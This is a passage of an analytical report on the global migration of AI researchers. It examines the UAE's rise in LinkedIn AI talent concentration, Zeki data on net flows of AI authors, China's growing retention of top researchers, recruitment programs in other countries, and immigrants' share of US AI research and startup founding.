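The requirement of two AI engineering skills may be fairly easy to meet. In the appendix, Stanford HAI lists machine learning, AI and deep learning as the AI engineering skills that members add most often, and "custom GPTs" and "AI productivity" as two of the fastest growing. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up with written instructions, without programming. OpenAI introduced the feature in 2023, so nobody could have listed it in 2019. If LinkedIn counts such skills toward the requirement, some of the growth comes from members having new ways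 to meet it.

The OECD's page *LinkedIn data* defines AI talent more strictly, as only people who work in an AI job. Growth under that definition would be better evidence about the UAE's workforce, because adding skills to a profile wouldn't affect it.

### Three ways to double the share

Suppose a country has a million LinkedIn members, of whom 4,000 are AI talent. Its concentration is 0.40%. An increase to 0.88% is a rise of 120%, almost the same as the UAE's, and it could happen in any of these ways:

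| | AI talent | All members | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.40% |
| 4,843 AI engineers move in from abroad | 8,843 | 1,004,843 | 0.88% |
| 4,800 residents add AI skills to their profiles | 8,800 | 1,000,000 | 0.88% |
| About 545,000 other members leave | 4,000 | 455,000 | 0.88% |

The second row is what most people would picture when they hear that a country has attracted talent. In the third row, nobody has moved, but residents may have learned useful skills. In the last row, the country has no more AI talent than before and has lost over half its other members.

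LinkedIn's membership usually grows, which lowers the share of members who count as AI talent unless their number grows at least as fast. If membership in the UAE grew by half between 2019 and 2025, for example, the number of members who count as AI talent there must have risen by about 230%. The 121% figure could therefore understate the growth in the country's AI workforce.

A country's AI talent concentration can double without a net gain from migration, as India's did. India had a net loss of 1.28 AI workers per 10,000 LinkedIn members in 2025, according to the LinkedIn data in Stanford HAI's line chart of migration. Indonesia and Brazil, where concentration also more than doubled, had small net losses too. The growth in all three countries must have come mainly from people who already lived there and who trained in AI, updated their profiles or joined LinkedIn for the first time.

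### Fast growth from a low level

Israel had the highest concentration in 2025, at 2.1%, followed by Singapore (1.8%) and Luxembourg (1.6%). The UAE wasn't among the top 15, so it must have been below Cyprus, which came fifteenth with 0.95%.

A separate chart of concentration by gender gives a closer estimate. Its two values for the UAE are 0.68% and 0.72%, or roughly 0.7% overall. The overall figure is approximate because LinkedIn leaves out members whose gender it can't infer. The appendix gives 0.88% for the United States.

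Dividing each 2025 level by its growth gives the level in 2019:

| | 2019 | 2025 | Growth | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | about 0.32% | about 0.70% | 121% | about 0.38 |
| India | 0.46% | 1.01% | 120% | 0.55 |
| Cyprus | 0.45% | 0.95% | 112% | 0.50 |

India and Cyprus added more percentage points than the UAE, although their growth rates were lower. Israel would have matched the UAE's increase in points by growing only about 22%. Both measures are valid, but ranking by percentage growth favors countries that started low.

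Comparing levels between countries is also difficult because LinkedIn's coverage of a country can affect its measured concentration. LinkedIn warns of this in the appendix and says the figures "should be used with caution." If mostly office workers use LinkedIn in one country, while waiters and electricians also use it in another, the first will have a higher measured concentration even if the two workforces are identical.

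The report also makes it hard to tell how unusual the UAE's growth was. Stanford HAI writes that concentration grew by at least 75% in every country in the sample. But according to a footnote, the chart shows only the top 15 countries, and Turkey is last with 75%. The countries left off the chart must have grown by 75% or less, so the statement could be true only if they all grew by almost exactly 75%. Stanford HAI probably described the 15 countries on the chart as the whole sample. The missing values should be in the report's public data.

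Even so, growth of 75% or more in countries as different as Iceland, Brazil and Turkey suggests a common cause, most likely a worldwide rush to learn and advertise AI skills. The UAE's share rose 26% relative to Turkey's.

The percentage also depends on the starting year. Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia & UAE surge ahead in global AI talent race*, an article on the previous edition of the AI Index, reported that the UAE's growth was 168% over eight years. The newsletter called this growth in the "AI talent pool," but it was probably the same measure starting from 2016. The two percentages can't be combined because Stanford HAI changed its description of AI talent between the editions.

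### How much of the rise could be migration?

Migration could explain much of the rise in the UAE, unlike in India. The National's *UAE is magnet for AI professionals as countries compete for skilled workers* (2026) reported that the country ranked second in 2025 on LinkedIn's separate measure of net AI talent migration. Two charts in the AI Index give conflicting figures for its net gain, 4.40 per 10,000 LinkedIn members in one and 6.52 in the other.

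A rise from 0.32% to 0.70% is an increase of 38 people per 10,000 members. If the UAE had gained AI workers at the 2025 rate in each of the six years, and its membership had stayed the same size, migration would have added 26 per 10,000 using the lower figure and 39 using the higher one, which is between two thirds and all of the rise.

Migration's true share was probably smaller, because the pandemic disrupted travel early in the period and membership is unlikely to have stayed constant. If membership grew steadily by half, the UAE would have needed many more AI workers to reach 0.7%, and migration at the 2025 rate would have supplied between 47% and 69% of them.

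Some people also don't fit into either group. A programmer who moved from Cairo to Dubai in 2020 and added AI skills in 2024 wasn't AI talent when she arrived, so LinkedIn probably wouldn't count her move as AI migration. She still raised the UAE's concentration, and she was there only because she had immigrated.

### Zeki's 3,090 authors and inventors

Zeki counted 3,090 AI authors and inventors in the UAE in 2025, the fewest of the 21 countries it covered for the AI Index. That was 28.4 per 100,000 inhabitants, more than in France (27.5) and Italy (22.4) but less than half the rate in the United States.

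The UAE gained a net 2.58 researchers a month, or 31 over twelve months. That is 1% of its small stock of researchers, compared with 0.14% for the United States. In absolute numbers, the UAE's gain tied with Spain's for fourth place, behind the United States, the United Kingdom and Saudi Arabia.

Ata reports in *The UAE ranked among the world's top 10 for ChatGPT adoption* that the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* ranked the UAE first in the world for net inflows of AI authors and inventors, with a score of 2.58. The AI Index gives the UAE the same score, but three countries have higher ones. The bank may have ranked countries by improvement, since Ata also describes the score as a sharp reversal from the UAE's average for 2011 to 2024.

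If "reversal" means that the average was negative, the UAE was losing published AI researchers for most of the period in which its concentration of AI talent on LinkedIn doubled. The net gain of 31 in 2025 would then be a small, recent change that late profile updates could still alter.

Zeki's figures and LinkedIn's can both be right, because LinkedIn also counts people who have never published AI work. At a concentration of 0.7%, every million LinkedIn members include about 7,000 people counted as AI talent, more than twice Zeki's total for the UAE.

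Zeki's net flow may also miss many researchers who move to the Gulf, because it seems to leave out arrivals from countries such as Egypt, Jordan, Lebanon, Pakistan and Russia. Those arrivals would still add to the UAE's stock of AI talent.

### What the UAE has done to attract and train people

The UAE appointed a minister for AI and adopted a national AI strategy in 2017. Since then it has tried to attract people from abroad, employ them and train residents at the same time.

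The World Bank partly credited the UAE's gains to long-term residency for AI specialists, Ata reported. Foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of the population, and most need a job to stay. The golden visa, introduced in 2019, lets skilled people live in the country for up to ten years without an employer as sponsor. A LinkedIn report also cites long-term visas, according to Dayanand's *UAE jobs market shows renewed hiring momentum, LinkedIn report finds*. However, LinkedIn prepared the report with the Ministry of Foreign Trade, whose minister is also in charge of attracting talent.

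The visas plausibly helped, since researchers who can change jobs without leaving the country take less risk by moving there. But neither news account estimates how many people came because of them. The UAE also has no personal income tax, which would attract well-paid engineers under any visa policy.

**A university and state-backed employers.** Abu Dhabi founded the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in 2019, which has recruited professors from leading universities abroad. The government-funded Technology Innovation Institute develops the Falcon language models, and the AI company G42 has close ties to the state. These employers are the best evidence that the policies have had some effect, because researchers were unlikely to move to Abu Dhabi to build language models before anyone there was building them. The World Bank listed the UAE among a few countries making progress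 on building such models from scratch. This is evidence of skill but not of a large number of researchers, since a few dozen people can build a model.

Employers outside these institutions also want AI workers. AI jobs made up 2.87% of job postings in the UAE in 2025, compared with 2.56% in the United States.

The UAE and the United States are building a data center campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. In a May 2026 speech, the UAE's ambassador to Washington, Al Otaiba, said that the first advanced chips had arrived and that the first 200 megawatts would be running "very soon." Access to chips could attract researchers who can't get enough computing time elsewhere. However, the campus's chips can't explain growth up to 2025, and data centers themselves employ few researchers.

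Dubai's "One Million Prompters" program, launched in 2024, aims to teach a million people to write instructions for AI systems within three years, Aletihad reported. It may have contributed little to the 121% rise, since LinkedIn probably classes prompt writing as AI literacy, which doesn't count toward AI talent. AI lessons became compulsory at all school levels in the 2025–26 school year, too late to affect the figure.

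Residents also seem to be learning more technical skills. Khan quotes the AI Index as finding that AI engineering skills are "accelerating fastest" in the UAE, Chile and South Africa. This supports the idea that part of the rise in concentration came from people already in the country, but the finding also relies on what people list about themselves.

LinkedIn could separate these effects with data it already has. It could divide the UAE's AI talent in 2025 into people who arrived with AI skills, people who arrived without them and added them later, and people who were already there in 2019.

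### Arrivals during the 2026 war

All the figures above stop at the end of 2025. A war involving Iran broke out in the region around the end of February 2026, so the ranking Sheikh Saif published in May described the UAE before the war.

No source gives the number of AI workers who have come or left since then. For the population as a whole, the war seems to have caused a sharp but short disruption:

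- Dubai's population fell by 61,000 at the height of the war, but by August it was 157,000 higher than at the start of the year, according to Christou (2026), in *Dubai population rebounds after dropping by 61,000 at height of Iran war*.
- Early data pointed to a steep drop in the number of migrant workers leaving for the Gulf from the main countries that supply them, MEED's *Iran conflict curbs migrant labour flows to Gulf* (2026) reported in June.
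- Employers were still cautious in July, but recruiters told Nagraj (2026), in *Hiring in the UAE ‘temporarily’ down, but likely to pick up soon*, that technology was among the fields where demand had held up.
- LinkedIn's data showed hiring and arrivals of professionals improving by June after a weak start to the year, according to Dayanand.

Most foreigners who were already in the Gulf stayed. The headline of an August AFP report in Gulf Times, *'No other option'* (2026), suggests that some had nowhere better to go. TradeArabia's *91% UAE professionals 'plan to stay put in the country'* (2026) is more positive, but a survey of professionals in the UAE leaves out those who have already left.

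AI researchers may have reacted differently from the average resident. They can find work in many countries, so they could leave more easily than a hotel worker whose family depends on the job. They are also more likely to have savings and a long-term visa, which would make it easier to wait out the fighting or return.

AI talent concentration can rise when other workers leave, so its 2026 value won't answer the question. Accommodation and hospitality workers make up 9.2% of LinkedIn members in the UAE. If they all left and none were AI talent, concentration would rise from 0.70% to 0.77% even if no AI engineers arrived.

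## Which other countries are keeping or attracting AI researchers?

Most of the researchers who no longer move to the United States seem to have stayed where they were. No other country in Zeki's data gained nearly enough people in 2025 to account for the American decline. China, which Zeki's data excludes, now employs more of the world's leading AI researchers than the United States, but it reached that position by training and keeping its own people. Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Union opened recruitment programs in 2025, too late to have much effect on that year's figures.

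### Gains and losses in 2025

The United States gained about 1,250 fewer AI researchers in 2025 than in 2024. Seven other countries gained AI researchers in 2025, but only 190 in total: the United Kingdom (62), Saudi Arabia (37), Spain and the UAE (31 each), Denmark (25), Switzerland (3) and France (1). These numbers are Stanford HAI's monthly averages multiplied by 12.

India had the largest net loss, 203 people, followed by Canada (85), Brazil (43), Singapore (31), Germany (29), Israel (23), the Netherlands (22), Australia and South Korea (21 each), Finland (13) and Sweden (7). Italy and Japan gained as many people as they lost.

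The 21 countries' net gains and losses add up to almost zero, probably because Zeki counted only moves within the group. If so, a fall in the American gain must be matched by larger gains or smaller losses elsewhere. Only India's balance could have changed by that much. Its net loss probably peaked at more than 3,600 people a year. If that happened around 2022, when the American gain peaked, the reduction in India's loss since then accounts for nearly all of the American decline.

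Late data may explain part of that change. The rest would reflect more Indians staying in India or returning there, rather than researchers choosing the United Kingdom or Saudi Arabia over the United States.

Canada's loss is more surprising, because it had gained many researchers around 2020. Some of those who left probably went to the United States, but the chart doesn't show where they went.

### Researchers per head

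Switzerland has 110.5 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants, and Singapore has 109.5. The table lists the top countries by this measure, along with each country's net gain in 2025.

| | AI authors and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants | Net gain in 2025 | Net gain as a share of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 110.5 | 3 | 0.03% |
| Singapore | 109.5 | −31 | −0.47% |
| Sweden | 80.6 | −7 | −0.08% |
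| Finland | 77.6 | −13 | −0.30% |
| Netherlands | 77.6 | −22 | −0.16% |
| Canada | 76.2 | −85 | −0.27% |
| Denmark | 65.3 | 25 | 0.64% |
| United States | 64.8 | 312 | 0.14% |
| Germany | 58.1 | −29 | −0.06% |
| Australia | 53.4 | −21 | −0.14% |
| Israel | 52.0 | −23 | −0.44% |
| United Kingdom | 49.6 | 62 | 0.18% |

Five of the top six countries lost researchers. Switzerland, in first place, has 9,980 researchers and gained only three in a year.

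A high number of AI researchers per capita mostly reflects the past. It includes people who grew up in the country, people who immigrated 15 years ago, and residents who never moved but recently published their first AI paper. Small countries also have an advantage if they host a large technical university or corporate laboratory. ETH Zurich and Google's Zurich office raise the Swiss figure a lot because Switzerland has only about nine million inhabitants, but they would barely change the US figure.

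Saudi Arabia had the largest relative gain in the dataset. It gained 37 people, or 1.1% of its stock of AI researchers, though it is not among the fifteen countries in the ranking.

### China's homegrown researchers

Rogelberg suggested in Fortune that China's momentum might be slowing the flow of talent to the United States. Zeki's data exclude China, so evidence for or against this has to come from conference papers.

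The most detailed recent count is Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. Ma used to run MacroPolo, the think tank behind the earlier NeurIPS studies. The NeurIPS 2025 papers had 25,677 authors, and Ma and Yang traced the full careers of more than 10,000 of them (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). They used the histories that researchers enter on OpenReview, the site where they submit papers.

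The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports the share of top AI researchers working in different countries. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the share of China-educated researchers who stayed in China.

| Leading AI researchers | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work in China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| Work in the United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
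| Have a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Of those, the share who work in China | 57% | 69% |

People who had studied in China and stayed there account for almost all of China's rise. Based on the last two rows, they made up about 26% of the whole group in 2022 (57% of 46%) and about 39% in 2025 (69% of 57%). That increase is about 13 of the 13.5 percentage points by which China's total share rose.

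About half of the rise in China's share came from training more researchers and half from keeping more of them. If the proportion who stayed had remained at 57% in 2025, China's share would have risen by about six points.

The same figures imply that only about 4% of the leading researchers working in China took their first degree elsewhere. People with Chinese first degrees who work in China make up 39% of the group, and everyone who works in China makes up 40.6%. Rounding could raise the 4% to about 5%.

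The Carnegie Endowment study covers about 40% of the conference's authors, and people who fill in a complete career history may differ from those who don't. But The Economist's separate sample gave similar results for 2025.

Researchers who were educated in China and work abroad made up about 20% of the group in 2022 and 18% in 2025, so their number probably grew as the conference grew.

Other databases give very different totals. Digital Science, a research data company, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. Zeki counts 220,520 in the United States alone. Totals from the two databases can't be compared directly, because Zeki's American figure is about four times Digital Science's Chinese one, even though Digital Science puts China well ahead. By Digital Science's count, China has slightly fewer researchers per head, at about 3.6 per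 100,000 people compared with 4.1 in the United States. China's researchers are younger, and 47% are students, compared with about 30% in the West, The Economist reported.

### Thirty to one

In October 2026, the Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reported the Carnegie study's finding that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had made the opposite journey.

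The 1-to-30 ratio compares the number of American researchers working in China with the number of Chinese researchers working in the United States. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) described it as one researcher moving from the United States to China for every 30 Chinese researchers in America, which makes it sound like a count of returns. The ratio excludes Chinese researchers who go home, and they far outnumber the American researchers in China.

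IANS also wrote that the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States had increased. Stan explains more clearly that the share of US-based researchers with a first degree from China rose by four percentage points. The US AI workforce therefore became more dependent on people educated in China, while a larger proportion of those people stayed in China.

### Returns to China

The share of Chinese NeurIPS authors who return to China after a foreign graduate degree has more than doubled since 2019. Returnees who spoke to The Economist mentioned a strong job market, interesting work and being close to family. Some still thought America had the better research environment, or complained about the long hours at Chinese companies. The Economist also described pressure in America, where Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students in 2025, most of them Chinese,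 after lawmakers asked about its researchers' ties to China.

Ma also sees a push and a pull, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). He called the Chinese AI industry "formidable" and named DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as examples. Stan reported that Chinese AI and chip companies have also begun giving engineers shares to keep them.

More than half of DeepSeek's researchers with known careers have worked or studied only in China, which shows how much a Chinese laboratory can do with people who never left. The Hoover Institution found that foreign experience was more common among the 31 people who worked on all seven of the company's main papers, only 10 of whom had purely Chinese careers. But The Economist reported that none of the core contributors to the R1 model had a foreign degree. Both could be right, since the groups differ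 and a visiting post or an internship abroad doesn't lead to a degree.

Scientists in other fields have been returning to China in growing numbers for two decades. Stanford SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* summarizes a 2026 working paper that tracked authors in leading journals. The number of ethnically Chinese scientists who moved back each year rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. More than half of the nearly 10,000 returnees came from the United States. The paper covers chemistry, physics and the life sciences, so it doesn't show how many AI researchers returned.

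Counting returnees may understate their effect on research in China. After scientists there worked with a returnee for the first time, the quality of their own research, measured by citations, rose by about 8% that year and 15% three years later.

### Grants and visas

China has paid researchers to return since the 2000s. Its current Qiming Plan offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing, according to The Economist.

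Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang evaluated an earlier Chinese program for young scientists, the Young Thousand Talents, in *Science* in 2023. They found that it attracted good researchers, but the very best tended to turn the offer down. The scientists who returned published more than comparable scientists who had stayed abroad, mainly because they had more funding and larger teams. That is a success for China, though the study covered scientists in general rather than AI researchers specifically, and the people it followed already had ties to the country.

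Attracting foreign researchers is harder for China. On 1 October 2025, it introduced the K visa for young people in science and technology, who can apply without an invitation from a Chinese employer. The Carnegie data can't be used to judge the visa because it covers NeurIPS 2025 papers, which were due in May, before the visa began. In that data, 3% of leading researchers in China had foreign first degrees, which later studies can use as a baseline. Language, internet censorship and long working hours may matter more to foreign researchers than visa paperwork.

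### Travel limits on Chinese AI staff

China also stops some people from leaving. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) refers to reports from May 2026 that the authorities had prevented senior AI engineers from traveling abroad, for fear that Western companies would poach them.

By late September, China's travel limits had reportedly grown. Founders of promising startups, executives and leading researchers at companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba need permission from Beijing even for short private trips, according to Monitor's *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026). Their spouses and children now need permission too, according to both Monitor and Antipov's *Китай удерживает ИИ-таланты дома. Ограничения на выезд распространили на семьи* (2026).

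These limits are known from news reports. A separate set of published rules took effect on 15 September 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). They allow exit bans on people suspected of breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that threaten industrial or technological security. According to RYT9's *จีนยกระดับกฎควบคุมเดินทาง ขู่ระงับพลเมืองออกนอกประเทศสกัดเทคโนโลยีรั่วไหล*, the rules also cover Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies, but it is unclear how strictly officials will enforce them.

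The travel limits can't explain the rise in the share of researchers who had stayed in China by 2025. From 2026 on, they will make it harder to tell whether researchers stay because they want to. The limits could also backfire, because a Chinese researcher in California may hesitate to go home if a senior job at DeepSeek means asking permission to travel, even for a family holiday.

### The rest of Asia and Europe

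South Korea ranked fourth as a workplace for leading AI researchers in the Carnegie study, according to 이 (2026) in *최상위 AI 인재, 美보다 中 택했다… 한국은 4위로 부상*. The South Korean technical university KAIST ranked third among employers, behind Peking University and Tsinghua University. Two Singaporean universities entered the top 20.

Yet both countries had small net losses in Zeki's data. A country can produce more papers without any immigration, and Zeki's data probably miss moves from China, which matter a great deal to Singapore's universities.

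Europe did worse, keeping only 60% of the researchers it trained, compared with 89% for the United States, according to Stan. ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped out of the top group. Europe's recruitment programs bring in a few scientists from abroad, while four in ten of its own leading AI researchers work elsewhere.

### India

ThePrint reported that India was "transitioning from a net exporter to a net absorber of talent," quoting the AI Index. This phrase isn't in the section on Zeki's data, and India still had a net loss of talent in 2025 in both Zeki's and LinkedIn's data.

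More of India's best researchers seem to be staying than before. MacroPolo found that nearly all NeurIPS authors with undergraduate degrees from India worked abroad in 2019, but about a fifth worked in India by 2022. That is still far below China's share. Jagran's *AI टैलेंट की जंग* (2026), published in November, concluded that India had failed to keep its AI scientists.

Much of the disagreement arises because India has a large AI workforce but few leading researchers. India has the second-largest number of AI authors and inventors in Zeki's data, and its LinkedIn members list AI skills at three times the global average, ThePrint reported. But The Economist's chart of leading researchers by country shows only 28 in India, compared with 244 in South Korea and 2,152 in China.

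India mainly offers jobs with foreign companies. By 2024, multinationals had more than 1,700 technology and service centers there, with about 1.9 million employees. Most of these employees don't do AI research, but an engineer at Google in Bangalore can now work on products that once required a move to California. OpenAI and Anthropic have also announced offices in India.

Microsoft and Amazon have promised to invest a combined $52.5 billion in India, and Amazon says it aims to create a million jobs by 2030, according to ThePrint. Much of this money will go to data centers, which employ few researchers.

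The Indian government's efforts to bring scientists back have been modest. Its VAIBHAV fellowship, launched in 2023, pays scientists of Indian origin to spend up to two months a year at an Indian institution. The first round drew 302 proposals and about two dozen received awards. The visits may help Indian laboratories, but the fellows keep their jobs abroad, so Zeki wouldn't count them as returning.

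The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of about 10,370 crore rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years. Among other things, it pays for cheap access to computing power and for student fellowships. This could persuade some graduates to stay in India, since a lack of chips gives AI researchers a good reason to leave.

### Programs in Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Union

Several governments saw the cuts to American science in 2025 as a chance to recruit. The table shows what they announced.

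| Program | Announced | Budget | Planned places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: Global Impact+ Research Talent Initiative | December 2025 | Up to C$1.7 billion over more than a decade | More than 1,000 |
| United Kingdom: Global Talent Fund | June 2025 | £54 million over five years | 60 to 80, including team members |
| European Union: Choose Europe for Science | May 2025 | €500 million for 2025 to 2027 | No overall target |
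| Aix-Marseille University: Safe Place for Science | March 2025 | €15 million over three years | About 20 |

All four programs cover many fields, so only some of the places will go to AI researchers. The British fund offers 60 to 80 places in total, about as many as the country's net gain of AI researchers in 2025 alone. The United Kingdom also has a £25 million AI fellowship program, but it can support only a few people because each award pays for a research team.

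Canada's program is by far the largest relative to the country's size. If 200 of its 1,000 places went to AI researchers, they would replace a little over two years of losses at the 2025 rate.

Recruitment programs have been announced far more often than they have produced results. Aix-Marseille University's program received almost 300 applications and welcomed its first eight researchers in June 2025. More of its applicants came from fields under political pressure in the United States, such as climate science, than from AI.

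The main evidence so far at the European level is about scientists' interest in moving. The European Research Council doubled the extra money available to scientists who move to Europe, to €2 million on top of a normal grant. In the next round of its grants for established researchers, applications from scientists in the United States more than doubled. Most applicants for these grants fail, and some who succeed may not move.

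In July 2023, Canada offered work permits to people with American H-1B visas, and applicants filled all 10,000 places within two days. Many of them may have wanted a backup in case they lost their American jobs. Whatever the permits did for the wider technology workforce, Canada was losing published AI researchers two years later.

Other immigration policies work against the programs. In 2025, a researcher moving to Britain on a five-year Global Talent visa had to pay almost £6,000 up front, most of it for access to the health service, and about the same for a spouse. Canada began limiting student visas in 2024 and extended the limit to master's and doctoral students in 2025. In January 2026, it again exempted those at public universities.

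A good test of the recruitment programs would compare scientists who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one, and count how many of each group live in the country five years later. A list of recruits won't be enough to show whether the programs worked, because some recruits would have come anyway. For the programs that opened in 2025, the comparison won't be possible until about 2031.

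## What would fewer arrivals mean for AI research in the United States?

One year of low arrivals would make almost no difference to American AI research, but a decade-long fall could do real damage. Immigrants clearly do much of this research, but how much the results depend on the number of researchers is less certain.

Sheehan and Zhuang make the case for worrying. Over several decades, they argue, the United States built up a huge pool of elite researchers from China, and if that flow stopped it would have to scramble to train or attract replacements. The same argument applies to researchers from India or Europe. It relies on three claims:

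- Immigrants do a large share of AI research in the United States.
- The country couldn't replace them quickly.
- Fewer researchers would mean weaker research.

### Immigrants among leading researchers

About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, according to CSET, a Georgetown research center. The largest groups came from China, India, the United Kingdom and Taiwan. This definition is broad, since an American with a degree from Oxford might count as foreign-educated. But a different method gives almost the same result. Among NeurIPS 2019 authors at American institutions, 31% had earned their first degree in the United States.

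The most detailed evidence covers people who graduated between 2014 and 2018. Fry and Glennon (2025), in *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent*, followed 1,757 people who earned AI doctorates at 20 leading American universities in those years. They counted anyone with a foreign undergraduate degree as an immigrant, which misses people who arrived as children or for college. Even so, 52% of the graduates were immigrants, and more than 90% of all the graduates initially stayed in the United States.

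Immigrants were also more likely to join leading technology companies. Of the graduates from lower- and middle-income Asian countries, almost all from India or China, 51% took their first job at one of these companies, compared with 38% of other immigrants and 26% of Americans. Immigrants made up about two thirds of the graduates these companies hired. However, the list of companies dates from 2018, so it includes the bank Wells Fargo and leaves out OpenAI.

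Immigrants also make up much of some famous AI teams. Meta named 11 new researchers when it announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025. All 11 were immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025). Six of the eight researchers who introduced the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, were born outside the United States, according to the law and security publication Lawfare. These teams are weaker evidence than the surveys because people usually cite them for being striking.

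### Immigrants among company founders

Immigrants founded or cofounded 25 of the 42 American companies on Forbes magazine's 2025 list of promising AI startups, or 60%, according to the Institute for Progress' *Most of America's Top AI Companies Were Founded by Immigrants* (2025). Earlier studies of the list found 66% in 2019 and 65% in 2023. With so few companies, the small drop could easily be due to chance.

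*Immigrants and U.S. Billion-Dollar Companies* (Anderson, 2026) found almost the same share, 59%, among 775 private American companies worth at least $1 billion. Anderson wrote it for the National Foundation for American Policy, which argues that more open immigration would produce more startups.

Both figures count a company if at least one founder is an immigrant, which makes the share larger than it would be if they counted individual founders. Anthropic, for example, counts because one of its several founders, Jack Clark, was born in Britain. If a quarter of founders were immigrants and every company had three founders picked at random, 58% of companies would have at least one immigrant founder.

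But immigrants must either make up well over a quarter of the founders in Anderson's data or mostly start companies with one another. He found that 55% of the immigrant-founded companies, or about a third of all 775 companies, had no American-born founder. If a quarter of founders were immigrants and teams of three formed at random, less than 2% of companies would have no American-born founder. For comparison, a chart in the NBER's *Mixed Immigrant-Native Founding Teams Excel* (2026) shows that immigrants made up less than 30% of the founders of new American firms in every year from 2000 to 2021.

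Anderson suggests that without immigrant founders, America would have fewer than half as many billion-dollar companies and up to $5 trillion less wealth. This estimate assumes that their American cofounders and investors would have built nothing comparable. SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI account for two thirds of the $5 trillion.

A fall in arrivals would take years to affect these figures. Nearly a quarter of the billion-dollar companies have a founder who first came as an international student, and some founders came as small children. The students who stayed away in 2025 might have started companies in the 2030s.

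### Could the United States train replacements?

The United States and Canada are already producing more AI doctorates. Stanford HAI's count of new AI PhDs who took jobs in academia, government or industry rose 22%, from 362 in 2022 to 442 in 2024. Academic jobs account for 66 of the additional 80, which may help universities train more researchers later.

This is weaker evidence of replacement than it looks, because many of the graduates are immigrants. In 2024, 55% of PhD graduates in AI software fields at American universities were not US residents. If that share held among the additional 80, only 36 would be residents. Most 2024 graduates also started their degrees around 2018 or 2019, before the peak in Zeki's data.

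Eighty people is also small compared with the fall of about 1,250 in America's annual net gain between 2024 and 2025. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because more than half of the people Zeki counts in the United States have no PhD, and the country has other ways to produce them.

Undergraduates are a much larger source. About 121,000 people earned bachelor's degrees in AI software fields in 2024, and 89% of them were residents. If an additional 1% of those residents went into AI research each year, they would add almost 1,100 people, nearly enough to offset the latest fall. They would need several years of training first, and the number of graduates may soon fall, because the number of computer science majors at four-year universities fell by 11% between 2024 and 2025.

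Universities might struggle to replace foreign students with Americans even if enough Americans applied. *The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers* (Mahajan, Morales and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that foreign students help pay for the education of domestic ones. A department that loses foreign students may therefore have less money to train students, including Americans.

A temporary fall in arrivals could also have lasting effects, because fewer immigrant students now would mean fewer immigrant professors to recruit the next group. Fry and Glennon found that immigrant students, especially those from India and China, were more likely to have an advisor from their home country than random matching would predict. These advisors can judge degrees from universities that other professors may not know, and their contacts often lead to internships and then jobs. Ji Lin, for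 example, studied in China, earned a PhD at MIT under the Chinese-born professor Song Han, and later worked on GPT-4 at OpenAI.

Fry and Glennon describe how the system has worked but don't measure how quickly it would recover. Companies that want researchers badly enough might find other ways to judge foreign applicants.

### What skilled immigrants add

Even if immigrants do most of the research, the United States would not necessarily lose all the work they do if they weren't there, because someone else might do it. Economists have tried two ways of measuring how much would be lost.

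*The Contribution of High-Skilled Immigrants to Innovation in the United States* (Bernstein, Diamond and colleagues, 2022) found that immigrants were 16% of inventors but produced 23% of patents, or about 57% more per person than American-born inventors. The paper identified immigrants by the age at which they received a Social Security number, since people born in the country usually get one early.

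They then looked at inventors who died young. An unexpected death is unrelated to how well a team is doing, so any later drop in the surviving colleagues' output suggests how much that person had helped them. The drop was larger when the inventor who died was an immigrant. Using a model that includes these effects, they estimate that immigrants account for 32% of American innovation, more than half of it through their effect on the work of American-born colleagues.

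If AI works the same way, losing an immigrant researcher means losing more than that person's own papers. But the 32% covers every field and describes the average immigrant inventor. The people who stop coming may be less productive than average, particularly if companies still sponsor the researchers they want most.

Chance decides which companies win H-1B visas in the lottery, so comparing winners with losers is close to an experiment. Doran, Gelber and Isen made this comparison in *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (2014) and found that an additional visa pushed out other workers. Mahajan and colleagues used the same approach but found that an additional visa helped companies grow.

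| | Doran and colleagues | Mahajan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main lotteries | 2005 and 2006 | 2007 |
| Employers | About 2,750 | About 20,000 |
| Effect of one additional visa on employment | 1.5 fewer other workers | 0.83 more workers in total |
| Effect on the company | At most a modest effect on innovation | Higher revenue and a better chance of survival |

The Congressional Research Service's *Measuring the Impacts of the H-1B Visa Program on U.S. Labor Markets* (2025) gives several reasons for the disagreement. The earlier lotteries covered only companies that applied late in the process, and most of those already had other H-1B petitions approved that year. Doran and colleagues also assumed that each visa a company won added one foreign worker. Mahajan and colleagues found that each win added only about 0.3 college-educated immigrants, partly because companies that lost the lottery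 could hire immigrants in other ways.

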